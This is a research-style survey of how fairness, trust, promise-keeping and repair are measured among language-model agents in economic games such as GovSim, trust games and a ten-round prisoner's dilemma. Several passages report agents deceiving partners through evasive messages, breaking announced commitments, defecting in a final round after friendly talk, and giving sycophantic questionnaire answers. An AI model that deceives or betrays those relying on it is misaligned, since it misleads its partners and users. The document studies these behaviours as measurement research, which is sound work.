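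The Gini coefficient's ceiling holds only if no payoff is negative. In the trust game, an investor who sends 5 and gets nothing back has a payoff of −5, while the receiver has 15. The Gini coefficient is then 1, twice the two-agent maximum of 0.5. If losses and gains cancel out, the formula divides by zero. If two players receive penalties of −1 and −3, as they might in a game about prison sentences, the coefficient is −0.25, which is meaningless as a measure of inequality. An experimenter could count the investor's starting money as part of its payoff, but the coefficient would then be 0.5 if the investor started with 5 and 0.25 if it started with 10. When payoffs can be negative, the gap in points is the safer indicator.

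### Inequity aversion

A Gini coefficient describes a group, so it is the same for the free-rider as for the four agents that contributed. To describe an individual's attitude to unequal payoffs, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people act as if they subtracted something from their own payoff for every point of difference. For two players, the value of an outcome to player *i* is

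*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *α*ᵢ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − *β*ᵢ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0).

The number *α* measures how much the player minds having less than the other (envy), and *β* how much it minds having more (guilt). As *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) explains, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that *β* lies between 0 and 1 and is no greater than *α*, so that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

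A defected on its last move in the ten-round record. If A expected B to cooperate, it could choose between 29 points each and 31 points against B's 26. Defecting is worth 31 − 5*β*, which is more than 29 only if *β*, A's guilt, is below 0.4. The formula also suggests that B may have defected in round 5 to equalize the scores. After A's betrayal, A had 14 points and B had 9, and B's defection brought it level at 14.

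In larger groups, the formula averages the differences over the other members. The free-rider in the public goods game values its present payoff at 22.8 − 10*β* and would get 16 if it contributed like everyone else. It would therefore contribute only if *β* were above 0.68, a high degree of guilt. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) gives typical estimates for people of 0.2 to 0.3 for *β* and 0.6 to 1.0 for *α*.

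### Offers and rejections in the ultimatum game

Experimenters usually estimate *α* and *β* from the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing. A responder offered *s* out of 10 accepts if *s* − *α*(10 − 2*s*) is at least 0, or

*s* ≥ 10*α* / (1 + 2*α*).

With *α* between 0.6 and 1.0, the responder rejects any offer below a threshold of about 27% to 33% of the sum. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that in experiments across cultures, people offer around 40% to 50%, and about half of responders reject offers below 20%.

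In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) checked whether nine language models could work out the payoffs, then fitted the formula to those that could. The models generally showed more guilt and less envy than people: they offered generously and accepted low offers. One exception, Llama 2 13B, rejected every offer. Corazzini and colleagues found the same pattern of high guilt and low envy in Gemma-7B, a small open model. They varied the sum from 2 to 10 units and repeated each configuration 100 times. In versions that gave the players a gender, Gemma offered 46% to 48% of the sum on average. As a responder, it accepted almost any positive offer. The estimates were 0.454 for *α* (envy) and 0.542 for *β* (guilt), which violates Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that *β* is no greater than *α*.

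The estimates of *α* and *β* for Gemma are both less precise than they look. A responder with an *α* of 0.454 should reject offers of 1 or 2 units out of 10, but Gemma accepted both. Accepting 1 out of 10 implies an *α* of at most 0.125, while accepting 1 out of 3 only implies an *α* of at most 1, so the small sums may have pushed the estimate up. The estimate of *β* is ambiguous because a proposer may offer nearly half either to avoid having more than the responder or to avoid a rejection. A dictator game, in which the other player has to accept the split, would distinguish the two.

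In other experiments, agents do reject low offers. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), agents with profiles based on survey data offered an average of 41 out of 100 and rejected low offers far more often. According to a literature summary in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), language models tend to reject low offers unless the prompt tells them to act as purely rational maximisers, and their resemblance to people depends on the model and the wording. Such rejections are therefore weak evidence of a settled dislike of unfairness. The wording can also introduce the idea of fairness. Under one set of prompts in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), agents must pick a label for each move from a list that includes proposing "fairly" and rejecting "an unfavorable offer".

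Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of the ultimatum game. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced sadness or disgust in models before they responded, and most of them then rejected unfair offers more often, as people feeling those emotions do. The paper notes that the training data may describe this effect. A model that offers 45% of the pot may likewise be reproducing a well-known result.

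*Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) argues that rejections may reflect not just inequity aversion but also universalization, a form of moral reasoning in which people ask themselves what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Someone who gives this reasoning enough weight never makes an offer that they would reject. Gemma doesn't either, but only because it accepts almost every offer. People are more likely to reject an offer if it is lower than the one they would have made, and by that standard Gemma should have rejected many of the offers it accepted.

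### Equality and survival in a shared-resource game

Universalization had a practical effect in GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month they decide privately how much to catch, learn what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, without reducing the stock. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and fishing ends. Two other scenarios, about pasture and pollution, use the same mathematics.

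Piatti and colleagues define equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' total catches. Survival time is the number of months before collapse, up to 12, and the survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12. They ran each scenario five times with each of fifteen models. The table gives averages for six of the models, with equality as a percentage.

| Model | Equality | Survival rate | Months survived | Gain per agent |
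|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57.3 | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7 | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 91.0 | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 | 91.4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 91.4 | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |

The Llama-3-70B agents caught all the fish in the first month and shared them almost equally, a case of universal free-riding. Each gained 20 units, whereas catching 10 a month for a year would have brought each of them 120. GPT-4 and Claude-3 Opus had identical equality scores, although Opus's groups survived seven times as often. With five agents, the ceiling on the Gini coefficient keeps equality from falling below 20%, so Llama-3-8B's score of 57.3% is just over halfway from perfect equality to the worst possible result.

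Equality was more informative when one agent behaved differently from the rest. Piatti and colleagues took an established group of four GPT-4o agents and added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit. Equality fell from 94.4% to 71.7%, and the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In another test, survival improved significantly when agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

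Newer models survive more often, but their equality scores are still hard to interpret. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) added a measure of need by permanently removing any agent that didn't have 7 units a round from its catch or savings. When fish were plentiful and agents couldn't make laws, GPT-5.4 Mini had a Gini coefficient of 0, and all five agents lasted the full 12 rounds in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a low coefficient, 0.048, but its lake collapsed after an average of 2.6 rounds. Mistral Large 3 had the highest coefficient, 0.208. Its lake lasted all 12 rounds, but an average of only 1.6 agents remained. Agents that drop out stop catching fish, which accounts for part of this inequality.

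In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can support only four of the five agents, and the group can pass laws by majority vote, including laws that expel members. Rehm found that letting the agents reason at length before acting raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 2.5% to 27.5%, and that giving the group a treasury of 100 units instead had the same effect. With longer reasoning, all eleven successful groups had expelled someone. With the treasury, ten of the eleven kept all five members and passed laws that used the reserve to cover shortfalls, which amounts to sharing by need. The average Gini coefficient was 0.174 with longer reasoning and 0.093 with the treasury, so measuring inequality helped to distinguish groups with the same survival rate.

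The votes also depended on how the ballot presented a law. Rehm put one expulsion law to agents in several forms. The law got 8% approval when the ballot named the agent who would have to leave immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis.

A group can divide payoffs almost equally and still lose most of what it could have earned, even when one agent has far more power than the others. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents draw on a renewable pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In one version, a "king" moves last and can take everything that remains. With a king, groups of GPT-4o agents had an equality score of 0.960 and a total payoff of 953. GPT-5 groups scored 0.952 but earned only 185 because their pool collapsed after an average of 3.8 rounds. Without a king, GPT-5 groups earned 925. The payoff rule helps keep equality high because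 each agent receives a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what is left in the pool.

Some researchers combine such measures into a single score. For GovSim, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) weights survival time, survival rate and over-use of the resource at 2/8 each, and total gain and equality at 1/8 each. The low weight on equality reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a group that depletes the resource still earns credit for fairness if it divides the harvest equally.

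### Inequality on networks

Payoffs can also differ because some agents have more partners. In *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, de Curtò and de Zarzà placed 40 agents on networks and had them play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours for 50 steps. Each agent's tendency to cooperate depended on its neighbours' success, its own payoffs and advice from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. At step 30, the experimenters made six agents switch to defection.

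Over the last ten steps, the Gini coefficient was 0.236 on a small-world network, where agents had 4 to 8 partners, mostly close neighbours. It was 0.359 on a random network and 0.420 on a scale-free network, where a few hubs had many partners and one had 17. Ten further runs on small-world networks averaged 0.237, so that figure is fairly stable, but the scale-free result comes from a single run.

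The difference is weak evidence of how fairly the agents treated one another, because each agent's payoff was summed over all its partners. Suppose a hub has four partners, each connected only to the hub, and everyone cooperates. The hub earns 12 and the others earn 3 each, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.3. On the scale-free network, an agent's total payoff correlated almost perfectly with its number of partners (0.992). The agent with 17 partners earned 2,051 points over the whole run, or about 121 per partner. Agents with three partners or fewer earned 351 on average, or at least 117 per partner.

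## Trust and the keeping of commitments

Trust means accepting a possible loss in the expectation that the partner will not cause it. B took this risk when it cooperated in the last round of the ten-round record, where A's move decided whether B got 3 points or none. Fairness measures capture only the result. Trustworthiness means returning value or keeping a promise even when doing otherwise would bring a larger gain. A was not trustworthy in round 10, because it defected when B could no longer respond.

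B's move does not prove that it trusted A. An agent with a taste for risk might take the same chance on the roll of a die, and a generous agent might cooperate because it wants A to have the points. An agent can also expect a partner to cooperate without trusting it. A probably expected B to cooperate in round 10 and used that expectation to collect 5 points, without making itself vulnerable.

Xie and colleagues combine trust and commitment in one construct, with indicators such as cooperation on the first move and the share of promises kept. But cooperating first is evidence that an agent trusts others, while keeping promises is evidence that it is trustworthy. An agent may keep every promise it makes without relying on anyone, or trust others too easily while breaking all its own promises.

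### Why trust needs risk

Blau thought that trust grows when one side takes small risks and the other reciprocates. If he was right, a binding contract removes the chance to learn whether a partner can be trusted, because the contract requires the partner to reciprocate anyway.

The sociologist Linda Molm and colleagues tested this idea on people in *Risk and Trust in Social Exchange* (2000). Some participants bargained over terms and made binding agreements. Others gave benefits without bargaining or knowing whether they would get anything back. The second group reported more trust in their partners, and their trust depended more on how each partner behaved.

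The two groups differed both in whether they bargained and in how much they risked. In *Fragile and Resilient Trust* (2009), Molm, Schaefer and Collett therefore let people bargain but made the agreements non-binding. Trust matched the level in reciprocal exchange only when partners almost always kept their agreements.

M3-Bench includes a deposit contract game that could help test this on AI agents. Both players deposit 2 points and then either cooperate or breach, and a player who breaches loses the deposit. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both breach. If only one breaches, it gets 5 − 2 = 3 and its partner gets 2. Breaching therefore earns the same as cooperating if the partner cooperates and 1 point less if the partner breaches, so an agent can cooperate without trusting its partner.

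An experimenter could have agents play ten rounds with a script that always cooperates, with deposits for half the agents and none for the other half. All the agents would then play a trust game with the same partner. If Molm's result holds for language models, the agents that played without deposits should send more.

### What a trust game measures

In the trust game, researchers usually take the amount the investor sends, *a*, as the indicator of trust and the share of the tripled money that the receiver returns, *s*, as the indicator of trustworthiness. The investor's gain is

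3*as* − *a* = *a*(3*s* − 1),

so sending money pays only if the receiver returns more than a third. Returning 7 out of 15, for example, is a share of 0.47.

Because the gain is proportional to *a*, an investor that cares only about its expected gain should send everything if it expects *s* to exceed 1/3 and nothing if it expects less. An investor that sends half must have another reason, such as caution, a wish to share or a habit of choosing round numbers.

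To separate trust from other motives, experimenters can compare the trust game with versions that remove part of it.

| Version | Who gets the tripled money | What decides the return | Main motives for sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | The partner | The partner | Trust, appetite for risk, generosity |
| No-return game | The partner | Nothing can come back | Generosity |
| Lottery | Nobody | Chance, with the same odds | Appetite for risk |
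| Lottery with a recipient | The partner | Chance, with the same odds | Appetite for risk, generosity |

The no-return game controls only for generosity, and the ordinary lottery controls only for appetite for risk. The lottery with a recipient controls for both, so it isolates trust best. Suppose an investor sends 1 unit when nothing can come back, 3 in the lottery with a recipient and 4 in the trust game. Generosity can explain the first unit, and willingness to gamble can explain the next two. The investor sends the fourth only when a partner, rather than chance, decides the return.

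The odds must match what the investor expects of its partner. An experimenter could state them in both games, for example by telling the investor that six in ten receivers return half. *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser, 2004) used this kind of control with human participants and found that they demanded better odds when the outcome depended on a partner than when it depended on chance.

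The share returned also needs a control, because a generous receiver would give money to anyone. The experimenter can give some receivers the same 15 units directly and test whether they share less with someone who took no risk on them.

### Stated trust and invested money

*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), an early study, gave language models human personas and compared the average amounts they sent in several versions of the trust game. It found that the models behaved similarly to people.

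In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) asked whether different measures of trust agree. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, each paired with a copy of itself. To build trust, they had the partner make small talk, inserted a ready-made friendly conversation, or told the model in its system prompt (its standing instructions) that it trusted the partner. They then measured trust with an 18-question psychological scale designed for couples, 36 questions about investing or sharing money, and a test of how often the partner could change the model's answer to a contested question.

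The measures of trust often gave conflicting results. After small talk, GPT-4o reported much more trust in its partner, but its investments hardly changed. All the ways of building trust made the models easier to persuade, even though the partner's argument was identical. Combining small talk with a trusting system prompt worked best for persuasion and worst for investment. Across all the versions, the correlations between different types of measure ranged from low to strongly negative.

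Buyl and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire answers came largely from sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what its listener wants to hear. The partner itself asked questions such as whether the model felt secure "because you know I will never let you down", so agreeing was also the polite reply. They conclude that asking models whether they trust each other can be misleading.

The investment score also has problems. The models mostly invested nothing, the whole budget or a simple fraction such as a half or a fifth. An average of 50% could come from a model that always sends half or from one that sends everything half the time and nothing otherwise, and only the full distribution would show which. Larger budgets also reduced some models' scores. Before any trust-building, Gemini's average fell from 58% with a budget of $10 to 33% with $100,000, but DeepSeek's was 75% at both.

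The score also includes questions that do not measure trust. These come from four of the twelve question templates that Buyl and colleagues used, each with three budgets. Two of the four ask the model to give money away or to divide a sum, with no return possible. The study adds these to the trust score, although they would have made good controls. In the other two, both players can invest in a joint project and share the proceeds equally. If the project doubles the money, an investor gets back exactly one dollar for each dollar invested, whatever the partner does. If it multiplies the money by five, the investor gets back $2.50. Neither investment can lose money, so neither requires trust.

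The models also only answered questions, and the partner never made a move in response. The study is good evidence that these measures are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence about how models behave when a partner can take their money.

### Counting kept promises

The commitment fulfilment rate is the share of an agent's explicit promises that its later actions honour:

*F* = promises kept / promises made.

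In the ten-round record, A keeps 8 of its 10 promises to cooperate and B keeps 9, so their rates are 0.8 and 0.9.

B's rate is 0.9 because it broke one promise in retaliation for A's betrayal in round 4. An experimenter could exclude promises made to a partner that has just broken its own without provocation, which would raise B's rate to 9/9. But B promised to cooperate after it had seen A defect, when it could have announced that it would retaliate or stayed silent. An observer should use 0.9 to judge whether B's messages predict its moves, and 1 to judge whether B betrays loyal partners.

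The result also depends on what counts as one promise. If A's ten messages count as a single promise to cooperate throughout the game, A broke that promise, and A's rate is 0. B's rate would also be 0, unless A's betrayal released B from its promise.

Most of the promises in the record were weak tests of trustworthiness. Before round 10, an agent that breaks its word risks losing its partner's cooperation, so self-interest alone can be enough to make it keep a promise. In round 10, the last round, keeping a promise brings no later reward. Each agent made one promise for that round, which A broke and B kept. A fulfilment rate for the last round alone would measure trustworthiness better, but it would take many games to estimate.

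Xie and colleagues calculate the consistency between talk and action as 1 − *V* / max(1, *N*), where *N* is the number of promises and *V* the number broken. An agent that makes no promises scores 1 − 0/1 = 1, the same as an agent that makes ten and keeps them all. It would be better to leave the score undefined when an agent makes no promises, and to report the number of promises alongside the score.

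### Conditional and vague promises

A conditional promise counts towards the fulfilment rate only when its condition is met. Suppose both agents had promised to cooperate whenever the other had cooperated in the previous round. The condition would have been met eight times for each agent. A would have kept its promise six times and B all eight, for fulfilment rates of 0.75 and 1. B's retaliation would no longer lower its rate, because the promise would not apply after A defected. Both rates equal the agent's rate of cooperation after its partner cooperated, so for this promise the fulfilment rate adds nothing to a measure of reciprocity.

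M3-Bench uses a language model as a judge to give each message exactly one of 15 labels, with separate labels for "promise" and "conditional offer". If researchers counted only messages labelled "promise", an agent could break its conditional offers without affecting its score.

Vague promises are harder to score as kept or broken. "Let's cooperate for mutual benefit" suggests that the speaker will cooperate but doesn't commit them to any particular move. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid discovery by the rest of a crew. The agents deceived one another mainly by being evasive, not by lying outright. They did this more under social pressure, though it rarely helped them win. A fulfilment rate would miss most such deception. Researchers could also show each message to readers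 who don't know what happened next and ask what they expect the speaker to do.

### When agents break their announcements

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play single-round games for three to five players. The experimenters wrote the announcements, and the prompt told each model what it had "publicly announced". The models took a different action in 56.6% of scenarios, with averages ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They might not have treated the announcements as their own commitments, just as a person might not feel bound on learning of a promise made in their name.

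Many of the broken announcements were also harmless. On average, models changed their announced action 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would harm it.

The later study *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of six games. Each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action. The share of announcements a model broke varied greatly between games, from 0% to 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 15.3% to 96.7% for GPT-5.2 and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick. A model's fulfilment rate in one game is therefore a poor predictor of what it will do in another.

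Opposite conduct can also produce nearly the same rate. In one of the games, five diners split a bill equally. Each earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but whatever the others order, a diner earns more by ordering the expensive dish. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00 each. Llama agents did the reverse and earned 2.99 each. Both models broke over 96% of their announcements, but Llama's partners were better off as a result.

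After each round, the agents also rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5. In a group of one Claude agent and four GPT-5.2 agents, all five ordered the expensive dish every time. At first most of them announced the cheap dish, but within a few rounds they were announcing their orders truthfully, and the trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4. Since none of them ever risked ordering the cheap dish, the ratings measured how well the agents could predict one another rather than how much they trusted one another.

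A single Llama agent did worse when grouped with other models. It earned 0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, who earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, who earned 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments and the other models did not. The payoffs are consistent with Llama ordering the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude, while the others always ordered the expensive one. But in all-Llama groups, the agents ordered the cheap dish almost every time, even though their partners had announced the expensive one. Belief in announcements therefore cannot fully explain Llama's choices, and it may have been responding to what its partners actually ordered.

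In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents that declared their intentions managed a shared resource more sustainably, even though they also used the declarations to mislead their neighbours.

Messages may affect the sender as well as the receiver. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open models play ten-round games with and without non-binding messages. Without messages, agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time, and two of the models switched almost every round. With messages, the rate fell to 18.9%. This measures steadiness rather than promise-keeping, since an agent that promised to cooperate and always defected would be perfectly steady. Messages also made mutual cooperation more common in these experiments. An agent may therefore match its actions to its promises partly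 because the text of the exchange makes its choices more consistent, without any sense of obligation to its partner.

### Defection in a known last round

Xie and colleagues describe a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between GPT-5.1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI. Both models could send short messages and knew which round was the last. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, when GPT-5.1 could no longer respond. A judge scored Kimi's stated reasons and messages from 0 to 100.

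| Rounds | Self-interest in stated reasons | Prosocial motive in stated reasons | Cooperative tone of messages | Strength of commitment in messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 34 | 88 | 91 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 63 | 71 | 86 | 55 |
| 10 | 94 | 28 | 61 | 22 |

Xie and colleagues interpret the scores as a gradual shift from cooperation to opportunism that showed in Kimi's moves only at the end. Kimi kept up a friendly tone but avoided a clear promise about the last round, so a commitment fulfilment rate might not have shown any problem.

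Standard game theory predicts defection in a known last round. The prompt had told Kimi to maximise its own total payoff and to explain its choice in light of the rounds remaining. An agent with that goal can cooperate early and defect late without any change of motive, because defecting only in the last round is its best plan against a partner that copies its previous move. In the early rounds, cooperation serves both self-interest and mutual benefit, so an agent can cite either as its reason. In the last round the two conflict, so the agent's stated reasons change even if its goal stays the same.

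Strictly applied, the theory predicts defection in all ten rounds, but a little doubt about the partner is enough to change this. Suppose that before round 9 Kimi believed with probability *μ* that GPT-5.1 would copy its last move, and otherwise that it would defect in both remaining rounds. Cooperating once more and then defecting would earn 8 points against a copier and 1 against a defector. Defecting twice would earn 6 and 2. Cooperating in round 9 is better if

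8*μ* + (1 − *μ*) > 6*μ* + 2(1 − *μ*),

which means that *μ* must be above 1/3. After eight rounds of cooperation, that is not much to believe. In 1982, the economist David Kreps and colleagues showed that doubts of this kind can sustain cooperation between self-interested players until near the end of a game.

This reply undermines the claim that Kimi's motives changed, but it does not make Kimi trustworthy. A trustworthy agent does not take the extra points even when it safely can, whereas the self-interested player of standard theory always takes them. Kimi's messages need a separate defence, because even if defecting is rational under game theory, that does not by itself excuse a friendly message that led the partner to expect cooperation. In another, clearer example from Xie and colleagues, an agent promised in round 9 to keep cooperating to the end and then defected in round 10.

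M3-Bench measures last-round behaviour as the share of the last few rounds in which an agent defects. Over the last two rounds of the ten-round record, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0. An agent that always defects scores 1, although it never betrayed a partner that had come to rely on it. Subtracting the defection rate in the earlier rounds corrects for this, giving A a score of 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 and the constant defector 0. M3-Bench also lowers an agent's behaviour score for defecting at the end, even though it instructs the agent to maximise its own payoff.

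A fairer test would drop that instruction and randomly assign agents to one of three conditions before the last round: sending their partner an explicit promise to cooperate, sending nothing, or writing the same sentence in a note the partner never sees. If agents that made a promise defected as often as those that sent nothing, promising would have no effect on defection. If the note reduced defection as much as the promise did, the effect would come from the text in the prompt. The test would provide evidence that making a commitment to a partner changes what an agent does only if the promise reduced defection more than the note did.

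## Relational investment and repair

Relational investment means accepting a loss now to keep or restore an exchange relationship that may bring gains later. In round 6 of the ten-round record, A cooperated even though B had just defected and defecting would have earned A more that round. Mutual cooperation returned and lasted until round 9.

An agent that trusts its partner takes a risk but loses nothing if the partner behaves well, whereas an agent that compensates its partner for a betrayal gives something up whatever happens next. Only the injured agent can forgive, because forgiving means dropping a grievance, but either agent can give something up to repair the relationship. An agent acting from habit may stay with a partner simply by repeating its last choice, without weighing what it gains or loses. A single move can involve investment, trust and forgiveness. When A cooperated in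 round 6, it gave up points, risked another defection and overlooked the last one.

### Staying despite a better offer

Sociologists have studied relational investment mainly as commitment, in which people keep trading with one partner although others are available. In experiments on exchange networks published in 1978, Karen Cook and Richard Emerson found that committed people used their power less, because they did not play their partners off against each other. In the earlier example, Y can trade with X or Z. If X offers Y 5 points and Z offers 6, Y gives up 1 point a round by staying with X, and the bidding that could have brought Y 9 points never starts.

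An agent that turns down a higher offer to stay with its partner may not be sacrificing anything, because the higher offer may be less reliable. *The Emergence of Exchange Structures* (Kollock, 1994) studied how uncertainty affects whom people trade with. Buyers can judge the quality of rice when they buy it but not that of raw rubber, so rubber buyers have more reason to stay with a seller who has proved honest. If Z delivers only 70% of the time, its offer of 6 is worth an average of 4.2 to Y, which is less than X's reliable 5.

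Lawler and Yoon's *Commitment in exchange relations* attributes commitment to emotion instead. In their theory, partners who have equal power and depend heavily on each other come to enjoy their exchanges and to see the relationship as a unit. They then stay despite attractive alternatives, give each other token gifts and contribute to joint ventures. The gifts are evidence for the emotional explanation because wariness of strangers does not explain them. *Risk and trust in social exchange*, an experiment by Molm and colleagues, also found stronger emotional commitment when people gave without a binding agreement than when they negotiated one.

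Apparent loyalty in language models may be only habit. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model passed arithmetic questions to one of two other agents for 50 rounds. One agent answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the model could see both records. GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B tended to settle on one agent within a few rounds and stay with it, often the less accurate one. Neither agent's accuracy depended on how often the model chose it, so loyalty could not lead to better answers later.

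Other lasting ties are no better as evidence of commitment. Agents formed strong pairs in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), but they had no goals, which the paper suggests is why the pairs formed. In Wang and colleagues' three-agent society, trade continued after a breach, but no agent had an equivalent partner to turn to. An experimenter could measure commitment directly by giving an agent a current partner and an alternative who are equally reliable, then raising the alternative's offer until the agent switches. The measure would be the largest gain the agent turns down to stay with its current partner.

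### Measuring repair

A breakdown is one or more consecutive rounds without mutual cooperation, after cooperation had been established. In the record, rounds 4 and 5 form one breakdown, and round 10 starts another. Four measures describe how the first was repaired.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Repair rate | Share of breakdowns, with rounds left to play, after which mutual cooperation returns | 1/1 |
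| Delay | Rounds from the start of the breakdown to the return of mutual cooperation | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Stability | Share of rounds with mutual cooperation, from its return to the end of the game | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Payoff given up | Best possible payoff against the partner's move minus the payoff earned, summed from the second round of the breakdown to the return | A: 1 + 2 = 3; B: 0 + 2 = 2 |

The last measure leaves out the first round of the breakdown because B had no information about the betrayal when it cooperated in round 4. A and B each earned 17 points in rounds 5 to 10. They would have earned 6 each by defecting throughout, so if that was the alternative, the repair left each of them 11 points better off.

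The first three measures describe the pair, since neither agent can restore mutual cooperation alone. Only the payoff an agent gives up describes that agent individually, and it doesn't show why the agent gave it up.

In M3-Bench's game about insurance fraud, Xie and colleagues list trust recovery and apologies as separate signals. This is sensible, because an agent can apologise without restoring anything. But none of the 15 labels their judge can give a message is for apologies, so the judge has to label an apology as something like "reassurance", "concession" or "defense".

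### When the game ends too soon

A started a breakdown in round 10, the last round, so the agents had no chance to repair it. Counting it as a failure would cut the repair rate from 1 to 1/2. Statisticians call such a case censored, which means that observation ended before the event of interest could be seen.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, counts each case only for as long as someone observed it. Let *h*ₖ be the number of repairs in the *k*th round after a breakdown began, divided by the number of breakdowns that were still unrepaired and had a *k*th round to play. The estimated share still unrepaired after *k* rounds is

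*S*(*k*) = (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₖ).

In the record, *h*₁ = 0/1 and *h*₂ = 1/1. No round followed the breakdown in round 10, so neither fraction includes it.

The method matters more with many games. Suppose that of ten breakdowns, four are repaired in the next round and two more are still unrepaired when their games end after that round. Of the other four, two are repaired one round later, and the last two are still unrepaired when their games end. Then *h*₁ = 4/10, *h*₂ = 2/4 and *S*(2) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the estimated chance of repair within two rounds is 70%. Treating all four unrepaired breakdowns as failures gives 60%, and dropping the two that were followed for only one round gives 75%.

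Jung and colleagues treat censoring more crudely. They record the round in which an agent first defects, and if it never defects, they enter the round after the last one. If this rule were applied to repair, a breakdown that began in round 9 and never ended would be assigned a delay of 2, the same as the real repair in the record.

Survival analysis assumes that the end of the game is unrelated to the chance of repair. This is a weakness when agents know which round is last, because repair is worth less to them as that round approaches. Ending games at random avoids the problem.

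### Repair measures that disagree

The simulation in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (Shah and Pashea, 2026) shows why researchers should report the measures separately. Its main agent, which is not a language model, calculates how likely each of four scripted partners is to cooperate, then chooses one and invests between 0 and 5 units. One partner turned from cooperative to exploitative in round 81 and back in round 121, which left 80 rounds for repair.

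Shah and Pashea ran six versions of the agent 20 times each, five of which adjusted how firmly they acted on their beliefs about each partner. After the partner returned to cooperating, the versions chose that partner in 52.9% to 68.4% of rounds, compared with 25% for an agent that picked at random. Their average delay before re-engaging ranged from 3.5 to 14.5 rounds. Re-engaging sooner did not mean recovering more of the earlier payoff. The fastest version recovered 98.9% of it, while the slowest recovered 104.3%, although it chose the partner least often.

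The average delays are also underestimates, because they include only the runs in which the agent came back, between 16 and 20 per version. If the agent never came back in four runs of the fastest version, counting each of those runs as 80 rounds would raise that version's average from 3.5 to 18.8 rounds.

### Apologies and compensation

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tests whether words are enough to restore cooperation or a payment is needed. It used four models (GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), each paired with a copy of itself. The prompt described the result of a prisoner's dilemma round that the agents had not actually played. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and gave a reason. After seeing each other's decisions, both agents chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

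In the main version, each agent got 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector got 0 and its partner 10. Two other versions had higher penalties for some of the outcomes where both agents made the same move. Apologising added no penalty points in the first experiment, which produced 8,160 records, most of them with a description of one earlier round. The second experiment produced 480 records without this history, and an agent that apologised could also take on some of its partner's penalty points.

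The table covers cases in which the apologising agent had defected against a cooperator.

| Model | Cooperation after a free apology: apologiser / partner | Apologies with payment | Average payment | Cooperation after payment: apologiser / partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% / 76% | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% / 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% / 66% | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% / 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% / 46% | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% / 100% |
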